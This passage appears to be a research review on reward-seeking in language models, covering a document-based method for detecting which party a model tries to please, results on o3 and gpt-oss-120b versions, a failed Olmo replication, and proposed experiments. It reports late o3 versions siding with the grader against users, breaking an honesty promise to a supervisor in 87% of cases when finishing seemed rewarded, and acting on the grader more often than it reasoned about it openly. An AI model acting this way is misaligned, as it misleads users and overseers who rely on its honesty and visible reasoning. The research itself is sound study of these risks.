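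The method uses documents to teach the model what the grader prefers, because a capable model that saw this preference in its prompt might suspect a test and give the answer it thinks the testers want. The documents have to describe two parties with conflicting preferences, because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that users wanted the same thing. In early trials without this contrast, the method could not show which party a model was trying to please. With the contrast, it identified the right party for three models that the team had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership.

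Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which trained for capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the conflict in the documents was between two of those other parties, the results changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing the documents. The trend towards the grader was stronger in some evaluations than in others.

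Another test made the model choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version also broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it had read any documents. Learning that the grader rewards finishing the task therefore changed little, while learning that it rewards honesty changed almost everything. The late version could be very honest, but its honesty depended on what it thought would score well. (Both sets of documents made the early version more honest than before, perhaps because they all discussed honesty.)

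Reading the models' reasoning would have revealed less than checking their actions. In evaluations for reward-seeking, two versions of o3 took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42% of transcripts, but reasoned openly about the grader in 30 to 32%.

Training that rewarded cheating had a similar effect on another model, gpt-oss-120b. Changing the model's beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points before that training and 86 points afterwards.

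Højmark and colleagues doubt that training on more varied situations would be enough to remove reward-seeking, and they expect more reinforcement learning to strengthen it. The o3 results fit what they expect from more training, but don't test whether variety would help, because the team compared stages of a single run and never changed how varied the training was.

### The effect that did not appear in Olmo

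In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (December 2026) reported trying to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3 and not finding the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

So reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model side with its grader, at least not enough for this method to detect. The two models differ in too many ways to say why. Olmo's training may have been too short or its tasks too narrow, its graders may have been harder to cheat, or the documents may have changed its beliefs less. The toy model would suggest that narrow tasks are the reason, but the comparison doesn't favour that explanation over the others.

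The paper *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* compares two versions of Olmo that differ only in about three more weeks of reinforcement learning on the same data. The later version remarked roughly twice as often that it might be in a test. Noticing a test is related to trying to please the grader, but not the same. Still, the comparison shows that the amount of training can matter a great deal when its variety stays the same, so an experiment on variety has to control for the amount of training.

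### Separating variety from the amount of training

*Physics of RL* describes existing training runs as too complicated to test its assumptions, and proposes experiments on small language models instead. Researchers would choose environments in which thinking about the grader helps, and fine-tune a model to do this occasionally from the start. They would train copies of the model on single environments, and measure how fast each approach improves and how far it carries over to other environments. Then they would train on groups of environments, and check whether reward-seeking can win from a lower starting share when the groups are larger.

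To isolate the effect of variety, researchers would also have to keep the total amount of training fixed in one set of runs. They could divide 64,000 attempts among 4, 16 or 64 environments, giving each environment 16,000, 4,000 or 1,000 attempts. In a second set, they could give every environment 1,000 attempts, so that the total grew with the number of environments. If reward-seeking increased with the number of environments only in the second set, the extra training would be a more likely cause than the variety.

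The environments would have to differ in ways that matter to the model, since 64 coding tasks with the same kind of test suite might amount to a single environment. Half the runs could use accurate graders and the other half graders with a few known flaws, to test whether variety favours reward-seeking even when cheating earns no reward. Contrasting beliefs of the kind Højmark and colleagues used could then show whether each model follows the grader or the user on tasks unlike those in its training. If the models trained in 64 environments followed the user more often than those trained in four, variety would be strengthening the intended goal.
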